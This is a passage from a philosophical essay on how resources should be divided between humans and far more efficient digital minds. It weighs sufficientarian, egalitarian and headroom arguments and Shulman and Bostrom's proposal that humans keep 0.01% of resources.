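Sen's weak equity axiom, from 1973, rules this out. If one person gets less well-being than another from every level of income, the axiom requires giving that person more of a fixed total. With equal numbers of humans and successors, humans would get more than half. A weaker reading only forbids giving the less efficient person less, so an even split satisfies it. The result is the same whether r is 1.01 or a million. Gilardone, in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, treats the axiom as evidence of how much Sen learned from Rawls.

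By 1979 Sen thought the axiom was stronger than he needed to reject utilitarianism, and he called James Griffin's criticism of it "telling". He needed only the claim that being worse off carries some weight alongside efficiency. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it doesn't guarantee humans any particular share.

Sen's example is also hard to apply to humans who have enough. It compares a man with a disability to a man with an exceptional gift for pleasure, and much of our sympathy for the first man may come from suspecting that he doesn't have enough. If we replace him with an ordinary person who lives well, it is much less obvious that this person should get more than half of the money because somebody else enjoys it twice as much.

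Ronald Dworkin's 1981 argument about expensive tastes counts against compensating inefficiency at all. He imagined a man, Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes and then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied. If justice required equal well-being, everyone else would have to pay for Louis's tastes. Dworkin thought this unfair and argued instead for equal resources, with people taking responsibility for what they want. He treated disability differently, as a shortage of personal resources that calls for compensation.

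A human body can be compared to a disability or to an expensive taste. It seems more like a disability because humans do not choose to need food and medicine. Cohen's *Equality of What?*, which borrows Sen's title, proposes "equality of access to advantage", so it matters whether a person could have avoided her disadvantage. Dworkin cared more about whether people identify with their preferences, so a craving someone would rather be rid of can count as a handicap. By his test, a human body is partly a disability and partly an expensive taste. Most people would be glad to need less medicine, but few would want to lose their enjoyment of food, even though human food costs far more than a successor's virtual meal.

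The comparison would change if humans could cheaply become digital minds. Someone who refused would be choosing to stay inefficient, and successors could reasonably ask why they should support that choice. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind might destroy personal identity. Refusing a procedure that one might not survive is very different from cultivating an expensive taste, such as a taste for champagne.

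Even if having a human body is like having a disability, it is unclear how much compensation humans should get. Dworkin suggested asking how much insurance people would have bought against a disability if they had all been equally likely to have it. Suppose people don't know whether they will be humans or successors, and each is equally likely. Someone who wants only to maximise her expected well-being would arrange to have all the resources if she turned out to be a successor and none if she turned out to be human. If she is averse to risk, the calculation is the same as the one for γ, with her risk aversion in place of γ, so she would choose insurance that gave a human more than half the resources only if her risk aversion was above 1.

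Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The analogy works well for what people need to live decently. But a society that pays for wheelchairs and nursing care mostly aims to bring people up to a threshold, not to make them as happy as a pleasure-wizard. The royal family clearly get more than enough, but nobody defends this on grounds of equality.

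### Domination and standing

Many egalitarians object to inequality because of what it does to relations between people. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we cannot say in the abstract whom egalitarian principles cover, because this depends on how inequality is bad. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* (Deveaux, 2017) associates O'Neill with T. M. Scanlon and Elizabeth Anderson, who object to inequality for reasons such as dignity, self-respect and unequal power. Inequality can let some people control others' lives, or it can mark people as inferior and deny them equal standing as citizens.

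These reasons don't always apply in the same cases as Temkin's. If successors lived around a distant star and never dealt with humans, Temkin could still call it unfair that humans were worse off, but the successors wouldn't dominate or stigmatise anyone. Successors who lived among humans could dominate them by controlling the courts, even if both groups were equally well off.

Giving humans a larger share of resources would do little to stop successors from dominating them. Suppose each human has 1 unit of resources and each successor has 1,000. If every human's holding doubled, each successor would still have 500 times as much and could outbid humans for almost anything. Rondel borrows Michael Walzer's term "dominant good" for something, like money, that lets its owner obtain many other goods. Reducing a wealth gap this large would help little, but a society could still protect humans by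 preventing wealth from buying verdicts and votes. Humans would also need secure rights to their share, because it would offer little protection if successors could take it away at will.

The main difficulty is making such rights last. Shulman and Bostrom ask how institutions could keep protecting humans if very capable machines outnumber and outpace them. They suggest, among other things, creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold those protections. They worry that engineering minds to consent may itself be wrong. Relational egalitarians have a further reason to worry, because minds built to support human privileges seem more like servants than equals.

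Equal standing also gives successors claims against humans. If there are 1,000 successors for every human and each individual has one vote, humans have about 0.1% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the digital majority would then control transfer payments and the system of property rights. They suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could copy themselves. We might, for example, require anyone who made copies to share a single vote with them. A similar rule for digital minds could stop people from winning elections by creating new voters, without implying that humans matter more than digital minds.

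In one kind of case, humans may need more resources because successors have more. Deveaux discusses Debra Satz's work on positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them others have. A lawyer who would be good enough in a world of humans may be useless against an opponent who spends 1,000 times as much. Humans could then need as much to spend on lawyers as successors do, though not an equal share of everything, and a cap on legal spending might work just as well. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen, whom Deveaux also discusses, would say that a human who is outspent in this way lacks enough because of what others have. On their view, she is claiming only what she needs to reach the threshold.

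### Evidence that inequality harms people who have enough

Deveaux argues that Frankfurt is wrong to reduce the harms of inequality to poverty. Her best evidence is the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. The first, begun in 1967, followed more than 18,000 civil servants. Men in the lowest grades had three times the rate of heart disease of men in the highest, although none of them were poor. Habits such as smoking explained only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease. The researchers attributed the lower grades' poorer health to chronic stress and lack of control over their work. A second study, of more than 10,000 men and women, also found that low job status predicted a much higher risk of heart disease.

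Other studies she cites compare whole societies. One, covering 48,641 adults in 33 countries, found less trust where incomes were more unequal, after accounting for average income. The evidence for a link between inequality and life expectancy is weaker. Critics accuse the link's best-known proponents of leaving out countries that don't fit the pattern, and education or public spending on health could explain some of it. Deveaux acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how inequality causes harm or how best to measure its effects.

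A sufficientarian could reply that the civil servants suffered from low rank and lack of control, which are separate from income inequality. Deveaux considers it disingenuous to separate them sharply in capitalist countries, where they nearly always go together, but they might not in a world with successors. The Whitehall findings would be worrying if successors managed the offices where humans worked, but much less relevant if humans had secure incomes and ran their own affairs. People may also compare themselves mainly with others like them. One study that Deveaux cites found that people in rich countries reported worse health when they were poor relative to others their own age. Humans might not compare themselves with successors in that way at all.

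Deveaux thinks modest reductions in income inequality could reduce some of the harms she describes. That may be true among humans, but cutting what successors have from 1,000 to 500 times what a human has would not change any human's rank. If living beside successors damaged people's health, it would lower their absolute well-being, and some humans who seemed to have enough might fall below the threshold. They would then have a claim under the positive thesis to whatever would remedy this. For the Whitehall clerks, that might have been more control over their work.

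## The interest in having room to improve

Imagine two worlds, Open and Capped. Everyone's life today is the same in both, and every human is at a well-being level of 100, which is exactly enough. In Open, a person who learns something, works hard or gets lucky could rise to 150, but in Capped no human will ever rise above 100, whatever she does. Neither world contains any successors. Most people would rather live in Open, even though no one there is better off now, because people in Capped lack room to improve. According to the headroom objection, this lack is a real loss, and a view that requires only that everyone have enough ignores it.

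The comparison needs two assumptions. First, suppose that nobody in Capped knows about the ceiling, since knowing might depress them and so make their lives worse already. Second, suppose that nobody in Open ever rises above 100, because everyone is content there. Otherwise people may prefer Open simply because some of its inhabitants will reach 150. That is an ordinary preference for more well-being over less, and successors can offer a thousand times as much well-being. With both assumptions in place, Open still seems a little better, though the intuition is much fainter. The remaining difference is one of freedom, since someone in Open stays at 100 because of how she chooses to live, while someone in Capped would have stayed there whatever she chose.

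For the objection to give humans part of the surplus, five things have to be true:

1. A person who has enough can still gain from having more.
2. She has an interest in being able to gain.
3. This interest gives her a claim on others, and is not only a wish.
4. Meeting the claim takes resources as well as the absence of a ceiling.
5. The claim holds even if the same resources would do far more for successors.

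Hardly anyone denies that people with enough can still gain. Frankfurt himself uses "enough" to mean meeting a standard rather than reaching a limit, just as a driver with a half-empty tank can have enough petrol to get home. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, humans can live only so long and feel only so much joy, and boredom dulls repeated pleasures. If the threshold for having enough were close to those limits, people who stayed at it would miss out on little, but the usual thresholds are far lower.

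### What people might want room for

A woman with a good life as a gardener may decide at forty that she would rather be an astronomer, so she has an interest in having room to change her life. Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, traces Shields's principle of autonomy to a broadly similar interest that Shields takes from John Rawls, the interest in living under conditions where people form their beliefs and act freely. Joseph Raz, whom Mills also discusses, thinks an autonomous person needs an adequate range of valuable options.

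But a range of options can be adequate even if none of them is better than the life she already has. An astronomer's life at 100 would do. Her difficulty is that changing takes resources. If retraining takes 10 units and she has exactly enough to meet the threshold, spending them puts her below it, so bare sufficiency may keep her a gardener. A reserve or a loan of 10 units would solve the problem, and neither has to leave her better off in the end.

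Achievement is different, because it can make a life better. Shulman and Bostrom describe an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas on which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into more and more intricate parts. Suppose someone whose well-being is at 100 spends thirty years writing a history of her valley. If finishing it would improve her life, she can't finish it in Capped unless something else in her life gets worse. A ceiling on well-being would therefore be extremely intrusive. A limit on her resources would be much less intrusive, since she could write the book with what she has.

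But a maximiser could turn the limit on resources into a ceiling on well-being. Suppose he guarantees every human a well-being level of 100, which takes 100 units of resources each, and one woman then learns to reach 110 with her 100 units. She now needs only about 91 units to have enough, so he takes the other 9 and the successors gain about 9,000 in well-being. Whenever she learned to live better, she would lose the resources this had freed. If he guaranteed her a fixed amount of resources instead, she would keep the improvement. So anyone who cares about headroom should want the guarantee in resources, at least for people whose needs don't rise.

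Having children also takes room. If two people with 100 units each have a child and nobody provides anything more, the three have about 67 units each. The positive thesis requires another 100 units for the child, but this meets the child's own claim to enough and needn't make the parents any better off. The requirement also can't extend to an unlimited number of children. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, and expect that societies would restrict how often they did it.

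Finally, room to improve might protect against a threshold that is too low. The New Rambler's *Why Equality Matters* describes people who lower their hopes to match their expectations. Frankfurt accepts that this happens and concludes that less is sufficient for these people. Applying that conclusion to humans who had lived beside successors for generations would be unwise. Mills recalls the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour, though nobody moved them out of his reach. Humans could likewise honestly report having enough because they had stopped wanting what they couldn't get.

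The resources needed for insurance depend on what sort of mistake people are insuring against. Suppose everyone gets 100 units, but one person in ten needs 140. Giving everybody a margin of 40 would take 40 units per head, while a common fund for those who fall short would take about 4. But if people have underestimated what a good human life requires, everyone needs the extra 40 at once and the fund is nearly useless. In both cases, the insurance is meant to get people to the threshold, so a sufficientarian can support it without giving up the negative thesis.

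### From an interest to a claim

Contentment doesn't remove the interest in headroom, because people who don't want to change their lives now can still want to be able to change them later. Frankfurt would say that people with enough have no active interest in pursuing more. That describes someone in Capped who is content, at least today, but the gardener was also content at thirty-nine.

The harder question is whether the interest creates a duty for anyone else. In *Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen argue that a person has a claim only if the people who would have to meet it can accept its grounds as relevant. They think claims about central areas of human life, such as health, education, political freedom and respectful social relations, pass this test. A claim to better opportunities for counting blades of grass fails it, however much the person making it would enjoy them.

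Axelsen and Nielsen compare two societies with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has good opportunities in all the central areas. In Squandaria, many people lack adequate health or education, but superb opportunities for grass-counting exactly make up the loss in welfare. They think Succeedia is better, and that people in Squandaria could demand policies that would make it more like Succeedia.

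This test supports a claim to be able to revise one's aims or raise a child, which any human might want to do. It doesn't support a claim to more well-being as such, since the extra might all come from counting blades of grass. The duty would fall on successors, who have no use for housing and may never raise a child. But a successor that can reconsider its own aims could presumably see why a human would want to reconsider hers.

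### The absence of a ceiling

Removing a ceiling can require no sacrifice and still achieve nothing. Mills imagines sitting down to write a philosophy article. If a neighbour comes in and takes his notes, she has coerced him. If he loses his pen or the light bulb breaks, nobody has interfered with him, but he still can't write. Mills calls this frustration and thinks it threatens autonomy too. He objects that Shields's principle protects people only against what others do to them. Mills recognises that Shields could reply that freedom concerns how people treat each other, and that other principles can deal with frustration.

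If successors own all the spare land and energy, a human without any share of the surplus can't use any of it without their permission, and somebody will stop her if she tries. Her position is closer to that of the man whose neighbour has his notes than to that of someone who has lost his pen, who lacks the means to do better but isn't forbidden to. So even someone who thinks that only interference matters has to ask how the successors came to control the surplus.

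The freedom to earn more might not give her headroom. Shulman and Bostrom worry that if developers keep copying digital minds until wages only just cover the cost of running them, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive. A law that let any human rise above 100 by working would then be of no use to her, so giving her headroom would take resources.

It doesn't follow that every human must already have the resources. Huseby discusses an example of Shields's in which a house buyer doesn't know the risks of a purchase but knows how to find out, for instance by calling a surveyor. Huseby thinks the buyer is already fully autonomous for practical purposes, since it is up to her whether to call, and nobody owes her more autonomy because she hasn't. Similarly, a human might have all the room she is owed if she could draw on extra resources whenever she chose.

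Successors could forgo far less well-being by letting humans claim resources on request than by handing the resources out. Suppose each human may draw 50 units, only one in ten ever does, and r is 1,000. If every human received the 50 units outright, successors would forgo 50,000 units of well-being per human. If successors used the resources until somebody asked for them, they would forgo about 5,000 per human on average. The arrangement works only for resources that successors can give back. If some of them need those 50 units to stay alive, honouring a human's request means deleting them, and few people would think her room to improve is worth that.

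### Satiable and insatiable claims

Shields takes the idea of satiability from Raz and illustrates it with having enough money for a bus ticket. An insatiable principle always leaves more to do. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, reports that Raz thinks the principle of making people happy is satiable but the principle of maximising pleasure is not, and that he criticises utilitarians for reading the first as the second. Raz claims that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable.

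Edward thinks that Raz contradicts this in a later discussion of a lifeguard who can save either three swimmers or two others. Raz says there is reason to save all five, and that saving three comes closer to that than saving two. Edward objects that anyone who accepts that there can be reason to do the impossible must also be open to insatiable principles. But the demand to save all five is satiable even though this lifeguard can't satisfy it, because the task is finite and a second lifeguard could complete it. Similarly, humans and their AI successors might each have a finite claim, and there might still be too little for everyone.

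Huseby shows that parts of a single value can differ in whether they have an upper limit. With autonomy, a person can be completely free from coercion, but she can always have more options or deliberate better, even if further gains eventually make no practical difference.

The interests that people might have in headroom can be sorted in the same way:

| Interest | What would fully meet it | Satiable? |
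|---|---|---|
| Being free from an imposed ceiling | Nobody stops people from doing better | Yes |
| Revising one's aims | Good alternatives and the cost of switching | Yes |
| Insurance against a low threshold | A margin as large as the likely error | Yes |
| Raising children | Enough for each child | Only if the number is limited |
| A long project | Secure means until it is finished | Yes for one project, not for an endless series |
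| Achievement | Nothing, since a greater one is always conceivable | No |
| A higher level of well-being | Nothing, unless human well-being has a maximum | No |

A claim to be able to rise by some amount is satiable if the amount is measured from a fixed threshold, but not if it is measured from whatever level a person has reached. Suppose the threshold is 100 and someone is owed room to rise 50 units above it. Once she reaches 150, she has used up all her room. If she is then owed room to reach 200, and so on, no finite provision will ever be enough. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, expects human desire and imagination, along with competition for status, to keep producing wants that outstrip available resources. A headroom claim that renews at every level would also outstrip them.

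The fixed version needs some explanation of why it stops at 150. Sufficientarians face a similar demand to justify where they set their threshold. In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall argues that no fundamental value makes their principle satiable at that particular point. He borrows a case in which a spoonful of caviar would give a hungry homeless man and a wealthy gourmet exactly the same satisfaction. Every sufficientarian would give it to the homeless man, and the reason can't be that he would gain more from it.

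Segall also rejects the suggestion that sufficiency serves the good of the group. With a threshold of 20, sufficientarians prefer two people at 21 and 22 to two people at 19 and 25, although the first pair has a lower total.

If Segall is right, nothing of value runs out at 100 that would stop humans from claiming more, and nothing obviously does at 150 either. The interest in being free from an imposed ceiling avoids this problem, because whether somebody is holding people down doesn't depend on the level they have reached. Segall's argument also covers only views that judge how good outcomes are by well-being, so it leaves open a threshold based on freedom or capabilities.

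### Building room into the threshold

A sufficientarian can reply that people with no room to improve don't yet have enough. Axelsen and Nielsen's view is a good test of this reply because they define enough by the opportunities a person has. On their view, a person has enough when she is free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of life, so good relationships can't make up for a lack of education. She needs several viable ways of living to choose from, but she still has enough even if she doesn't use her opportunities.

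Axelsen and Nielsen's verdict on Capped depends on what the ceiling limits. If it limits how well people's lives can go, so that nobody can succeed as a parent or a scholar beyond a fixed point, then people in Capped are under duress and don't have enough, even though they are at 100. If it limits only their opportunities, everyone will always have good schools, adequate health care and a decent apartment, but never a mansion or a yacht. Axelsen and Nielsen would say that these people have enough and no claim of justice to more. This is easier to accept than in the original case, because people can still do many different things with their lives and some will do much better than others.

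Accepting this reply means conceding that people at 100 units can lack something they are owed. But the reply does answer the objection to the negative thesis, which now applies at a more generous threshold. If room to improve requires 50 units, a human gets the same 150 units whether the last 50 count as part of having enough or as a further claim above it.

The two descriptions have different implications when successors want the same 50 units. If the human's claim is above the threshold, it must be weighed against a gain of 50,000 for the successors. If it is part of having enough, it has the special importance that the positive thesis gives to reaching the threshold, and on many versions of the view no gain to people who already have enough can outweigh it. So humans may do better if sufficientarians absorb the headroom objection into their account of having enough than if they accept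 it as a separate claim.

An objector might say that people at the new threshold have no room above it either. But if the threshold includes opportunities to improve, anyone who reaches it has room to improve. It therefore need not keep rising, whereas Crisp's advice to raise the threshold for people who live beside others in bliss had no obvious stopping point. Someone at the new threshold can complain only that her opportunities will never widen, which is a much weaker complaint than that of someone whose life can never get better.

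Hickey describes a different structure that Huseby has since proposed, with two levels. It is especially important for people to reach the first. The second may be much higher, and claims of justice end above it. Everyone below the second level has absolute priority over everyone above it. Headroom would be the distance between the two levels.

This would protect humans completely against successors who were already above the second level. If the levels were 100 and 500, each human would get another 400 units of resources, and successors would forgo 400,000 units of well-being per human, or 400 million at an r of a million. Hickey thinks that people who already defend one threshold take on little extra theoretical burden by adding another. That may be so, but nearly everything humans receive above 100 now depends on where the second level is, and because the priority is absolute, setting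 that level even slightly too high would make successors lose a great deal of well-being.

### Successors want room too

Successors can improve as well, and they have more to gain from it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-achievers" who pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation or getting distracted. They also imagine pleasures that boredom doesn't dull. If room to improve is worth what somebody could do with it, then the room provided by a unit of resources is worth 1 for a human and 1,000 for a successor. The headroom objection would then support giving the surplus to successors.

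Some successors might have no interest in headroom. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. If satisfying its preferences is all that makes such a mind's life go well, its life already goes as well as it can. Some theories of well-being, however, don't count preferences like this one, and most successors might not be so easy to satisfy.

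The human claim does better if headroom is satiable. Suppose every being is owed room to rise 50 units above the threshold. A human needs 50 units of resources for this, and a successor needs 0.05. If there is one successor per human, the two claims together require 50.05 units, and the human gets 99.9% of the total. If there are 1,000 successors per human, the claims require 100 units, and the human gets half. Successors who are already at 10,000 have used all the room they were owed and can't claim more under this principle.

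They could do so only if the claim applied anew at every level. But a human would then be relying on the same renewable claim, and she would again be comparing her gain of 1 with their gain of 1,000. She is therefore better off claiming limited room to improve than unlimited room.

Even limited claims can use up a surplus. Hickey describes a world with ten people and 30 units of resources, in which everyone is owed 2 units. One person could hold at most 12 units without leaving someone else short. If everyone were also owed one unit of room to improve, the other nine would need 27 units and one person could hold at most 3, so nothing would be left to distribute.

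With 1,000 successors per human and only 50 units to spare, we could give room to improve either to the human or to all 1,000 successors. Each successor has the same claim as she does, so their combined claims outweigh hers unless there is something wrong with adding them together.

### Enhancing the humans

The argument so far assumes that humans stay inefficient, but Shulman and Bostrom think that enhanced or uploaded humans could have at least some of the advantages of digital minds. If a human could become as efficient as a successor, a spare unit of resources would produce 1,000 units of well-being in either, and the maximiser would have no reason to prefer one over the other. The human would also need much less of the surplus. The 100 units of resources that now keep her at 100 units of well-being could take her to 100,000, so a guaranteed amount of resources and access to the technology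 would give her more room to improve than any share of the surplus could if she stayed as she is.

The maximiser would be eager to enhance her, whether or not she wanted it. If enhancing her takes c of her 100 units, the remaining 100 − c produce 1,000 × (100 − c) units of well-being. This is more than the 100 she has now whenever c is below 99.9, so he would use nearly everything she had to enhance her if necessary. The headroom objection doesn't support him, because it concerns what she is able to do, and forcing her to improve doesn't give her room to improve.

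Radical enhancement could also be expensive, at least at first, because of the surgery or drugs it would take. And it might destroy her personal identity, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. In that case the process would end her life and create somebody else who lived extremely well, and this new being would get the room to improve that she had asked for herself. Shulman and Bostrom also quote the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which they credit to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014). Under this principle, if two beings are otherwise alike, how they came into existence makes no difference to their moral status. The new being would therefore have no special standing for having begun as a human, and would count for exactly as much as a successor just like it built from scratch.

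Suppose she isn't sure that she would survive. If the procedure cost nothing and she wanted only to maximise her own expected well-being, she should accept even if her chance of survival were just over one in 1,000, since she has 100 units now and would have 100,000 if she lived. Almost nobody would accept those odds. An offer like that doesn't give her much room to improve, even though she is free to take it.

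Gradual enhancement looks safer. Seventy-three successive improvements of 10% each would make her slightly more than 1,000 times as efficient, and it is hard to believe that any single one would kill her. She could stop whenever she liked, which is the choice the headroom objection is meant to protect. It is much less clear that the being at the end would still be her. If survival is a matter of degree, her interest in the later improvements may fade as she takes the earlier ones, and she would have a stronger interest in the first few than in the whole series.

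Some people would stop early or never start. Axelsen and Nielsen say that a person isn't under duress merely because others have more perfectly enhanced health. But they define duress as pressure that would impede "any normal human being", and if nearly everyone else had taken all seventy-three steps, it would be unclear who counted as normal. Someone who hadn't taken them all might be unable to use a school or workplace designed for the enhanced. She would then have a claim to ones she could use, which might cost far more than her share of the enhancement would have.

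## The difference between a larger amount and a larger share

In the standard case there are only 100 units to divide, so humans can't gain much without taking a noticeable share of the total. That changes if a civilisation can use most of a star's energy. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26. Present human use is therefore about 5 × 10^-14 of one star's output, or one part in 19 trillion. If humans got 0.01% of that output and successors got the rest, humans would have about two billion times as much energy as they use today. For each of eight billion people, that is nearly five trillion watts, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses now. (They couldn't use it on Earth, because the waste heat would be more than 200,000 times the heat of the sunlight that falls here.)

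There are also other stars. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that our civilisation could still influence 20 billion galaxies. If the average galaxy has 100 billion stars, that makes about 2 × 10^21 stars, and 0.01% of them would give each of eight billion people 25 million. That average is a guess, and many galaxies are much smaller. But even if the average is a thousand times too high, everyone would still get 25,000 stars.

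### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. They estimate how good the third is by the standards of a total utilitarian and of an ordinary human. The other figures in the table assume that r is 1,000, that the utilitarian counts well-being as rising in proportion to resources, and that humans see no value in a future without them.

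| Policy | Human share | Value to a total utilitarian, compared with B | Value to an ordinary human, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 0.01% | about 99.99% | perhaps 90% or more |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it seems attractive, in advance, to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C. Suppose a coin toss would decide between A and B if there were no agreement. The toss is worth about 50% to each side, while C is worth at least 90% to both, so both should prefer C. Humans should refuse C only if they are more than 90% sure of getting everything, and the utilitarian only if he is more than 99.99% sure. Since A and B can't both be that likely, at least one side always prefers C, and usually both do.

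### Whether 0.01% is nearly as good as everything

The utilitarian's figure follows from simple arithmetic, but the human one needs an argument. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they arrived at 90%. He presumes they think extra resources do little for people who already live very well. He also points out that Bostrom was less sure of this in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", which suggested that a rich future might contain new and very resource-intensive ways for humans to live better.

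The estimate depends heavily on how human well-being rises with resources. The next table gives the value of C to humans as a percentage of the value of A, for one star and for all 2 × 10^21 stars.

| How human well-being rises with energy | One star | All reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| As the square root | 1% | 1% |
| As the logarithm, starting from zero at present use | 70% | 88% |
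| In proportion up to a million times present use, then not at all | 100% | 100% |

On the logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount of well-being. One star's output is about 13.3 tenfold increases above present use. Humans with 0.01% of that output get four fewer increases, so they keep 9.3 of the 13.3, or about 70%. With 0.01% of the output of all the reachable stars, they keep 30.6 of 34.6, or about 88%. The estimate of 90% is therefore about right if human gains diminish slightly faster than the logarithm and the whole reachable universe is available, but it is far too high if gains diminish as slowly as the square root.

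Luxuries probably do stop mattering quickly. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts this about mansions but denies it about years of life. Someone with 1,000 galaxies can live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The post is about inequality between rich and poor humans, but the same reasoning applies to C. If all the resources would give each human ten trillion years of life, 0.01% would give each a billion. I suspect most people would find it hard to care much about the difference, though someone who values every year equally would think C a terrible bargain.

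Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives other examples of self-interested wants that never level off, such as wanting ever more blissful copies of oneself or collecting galaxies for the sake of owning them. It also estimates that billionaires, who together hold about $16 trillion, give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. This is weak evidence that rich people run out of uses for money more slowly than one might expect, though billionaires may not be representative of people in general.

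The total may be larger in C than in A, which would count in C's favour. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* emphasises that a world with vast numbers of digital minds would produce far more than one without them. If they made the total more than 10,000 times as large, humans would have more with 0.01% of it than with 100% of what they could produce alone. C would then be better for humans than A even if their well-being rose in strict proportion to resources. But this comparison assumes that A has no digital minds to do the work. Humans who could keep the successors' labour and all its proceeds would still get more from A, but they would be treating the successors as slaves.

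AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, shows why people might prefer a share to a fixed amount while the economy is growing. In the scenario, which is presented as a recommendation and not a forecast, governments pay every citizen a dividend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the dividend rises with the production of computing power, from $25,000 per person per year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A citizen guaranteed a fixed $25,000 would have enough to live on in both years but would miss the 64-fold increase.

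### A claim of justice or a wise compromise

Shulman and Bostrom recommend C as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect the variety of moral views, and a sensible response to game theory and political reality. They call it a "wise practical compromise" that could be defensible whether or not the most basic moral theory would choose it. None of this is a claim that successors would wrong humans by keeping the 0.01%.

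The possibility of moral error can justify moving from B to C. Suppose someone thinks the total utilitarian and the ordinary human are equally likely to be right. The move loses 0.01% of the utilitarian's best possible outcome if the utilitarian is right, and gains 90% of the human's best possible outcome if the human is right. It is therefore worth making unless the utilitarian's best outcome matters more than 9,000 times as much as the human's.

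The simplest way to handle moral uncertainty treats the best outcome as equally important on every theory. Forethought's essay objects that under this method, a person who learned that the universe was a billion times larger than she had thought would have to give views on which size matters without limit less than a billionth of the weight she gave them before. The essay calls this absurd and finds that more plausible methods give such views more influence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would put all resources into creating super-beneficiaries, but they think it more plausible to set some aside for existing humans.

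Even when the hedge works, it doesn't show that humans are owed anything. A woman who pays part of a disputed debt to be safe hasn't admitted that she owes it. If she later finds proof that she never borrowed the money, she has no reason to keep paying. Successors who became certain that the utilitarian was right would likewise have no reason to keep hedging.

Respect for different moral views is closer to a reason of justice, since people who disagree may owe each other fair terms. But it is hard to derive 0.01% from this. Equal resources for every individual would give humans exactly 0.01% only if there were 9,999 successors for each of them. C would then be no concession to anyone, but with fewer successors it gives humans less than an equal share, and with more it gives them more. (Hong's group prioritarianism also yields 0.01% under one set of assumptions, but it, too, yields other shares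 under others.)

Bargaining gives humans a share only while they have something to bargain with. Once successors are more than 99.99% sure of prevailing, a utilitarian among them should refuse C, by the same calculation that favoured it before. Shulman and Bostrom mention contractarian theories, which hold that justice is determined by the terms the parties would agree to. Such theories might entitle humans to a great share if humans were very powerful, but by the same reasoning they would entitle powerless humans to very little. In a related discussion of how to weigh different beings' preferences, they say that bargaining comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'".

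Forethought adds that the result of a bargain depends on its timing. People who are still poor may get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources. Once they are rich, they may want more in strict proportion to what they get, which makes them much harder to satisfy. Humans might therefore agree to C now and regret it later. Forethought also warns that a party that cares nothing for some group's suffering could threaten to cause it and demand something in return for holding back, and nobody would think that justice required meeting the demand.

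A bargain can, however, create a new claim. If successors promise humans 0.01% in return for peaceful cooperation, and humans cooperate, the successors would wrong them by breaking the promise, whatever their reasons for making it. This is perhaps the best argument that a compromise can give rise to a claim of justice. Its weakness is that later successors will have promised nothing, and they could soon make up nearly all successors.

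### What a strict maximiser would give up

A strict maximiser cares about the absolute loss, so he will not be reassured that C is 99.99% as good as B. At today's average of 2,500 watts per person, 0.01% of the output of just one star, the Sun, could support about 1.5 × 10^19 people. With an r of 1,000, successors could get as much well-being from that energy as 1.5 × 10^22 people would, nearly two trillion times the present human population. All of that well-being would be lost so that eight billion humans could be extremely rich.

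The maximiser may not relent even if the value of the future levels off as the future gets larger, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* explains. Suppose there is an upper limit on how valuable the whole universe can be. The universe is probably so large, and so likely to contain other civilisations, that anything our descendants do makes only a small difference to its total value. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, so the maximiser would still value resources nearly in proportion to their amount. He would relent if the limit applied only to the difference our civilisation makes and was low enough for us to come near it, but Forethought thinks views of that kind face serious problems.

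The maximiser can also use the argument for C to object to C's figure of 0.01%. According to that argument, humans should accept a much smaller share because they lose little by it and successors gain a great deal. But if human gains level off at 1,000 times present use, about 5 × 10^-11 of the Sun's output would provide everything humans can benefit from. Moving from 0.01% to that share would then take nothing of value from humans and give successors nearly all of what C reserves for humans.

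*Convergence and Compromise* describes a division closer to what he would propose. People with ordinary moral views would turn the Milky Way into a utopia of the kind they like, and total utilitarians would use all the other accessible galaxies. The Milky Way is one galaxy in 20 billion, so the utilitarians would give up about 5 × 10^-11 of the total, whereas under C they give up two million galaxies. If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, each of eight billion people would still have about twelve. On the logarithmic scale, that is about 70% as good for humans as owning everything, compared with 88% under C. The larger share therefore makes humans better off on that scale, and somebody who thinks humans are owed it can't defend it merely by saying how little it takes from others.

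### When resources are still scarce

Nobody can use the Sun's whole output yet. If humans and successors shared only Earth, or an economy that had just begun to spread beyond it, leaving humans 0.01% would be cruel. The table gives the amounts for eight billion people.

| Total energy in use | Share that equals present human use | What 0.01% gives each person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times present human use | 1% | 25 watts |
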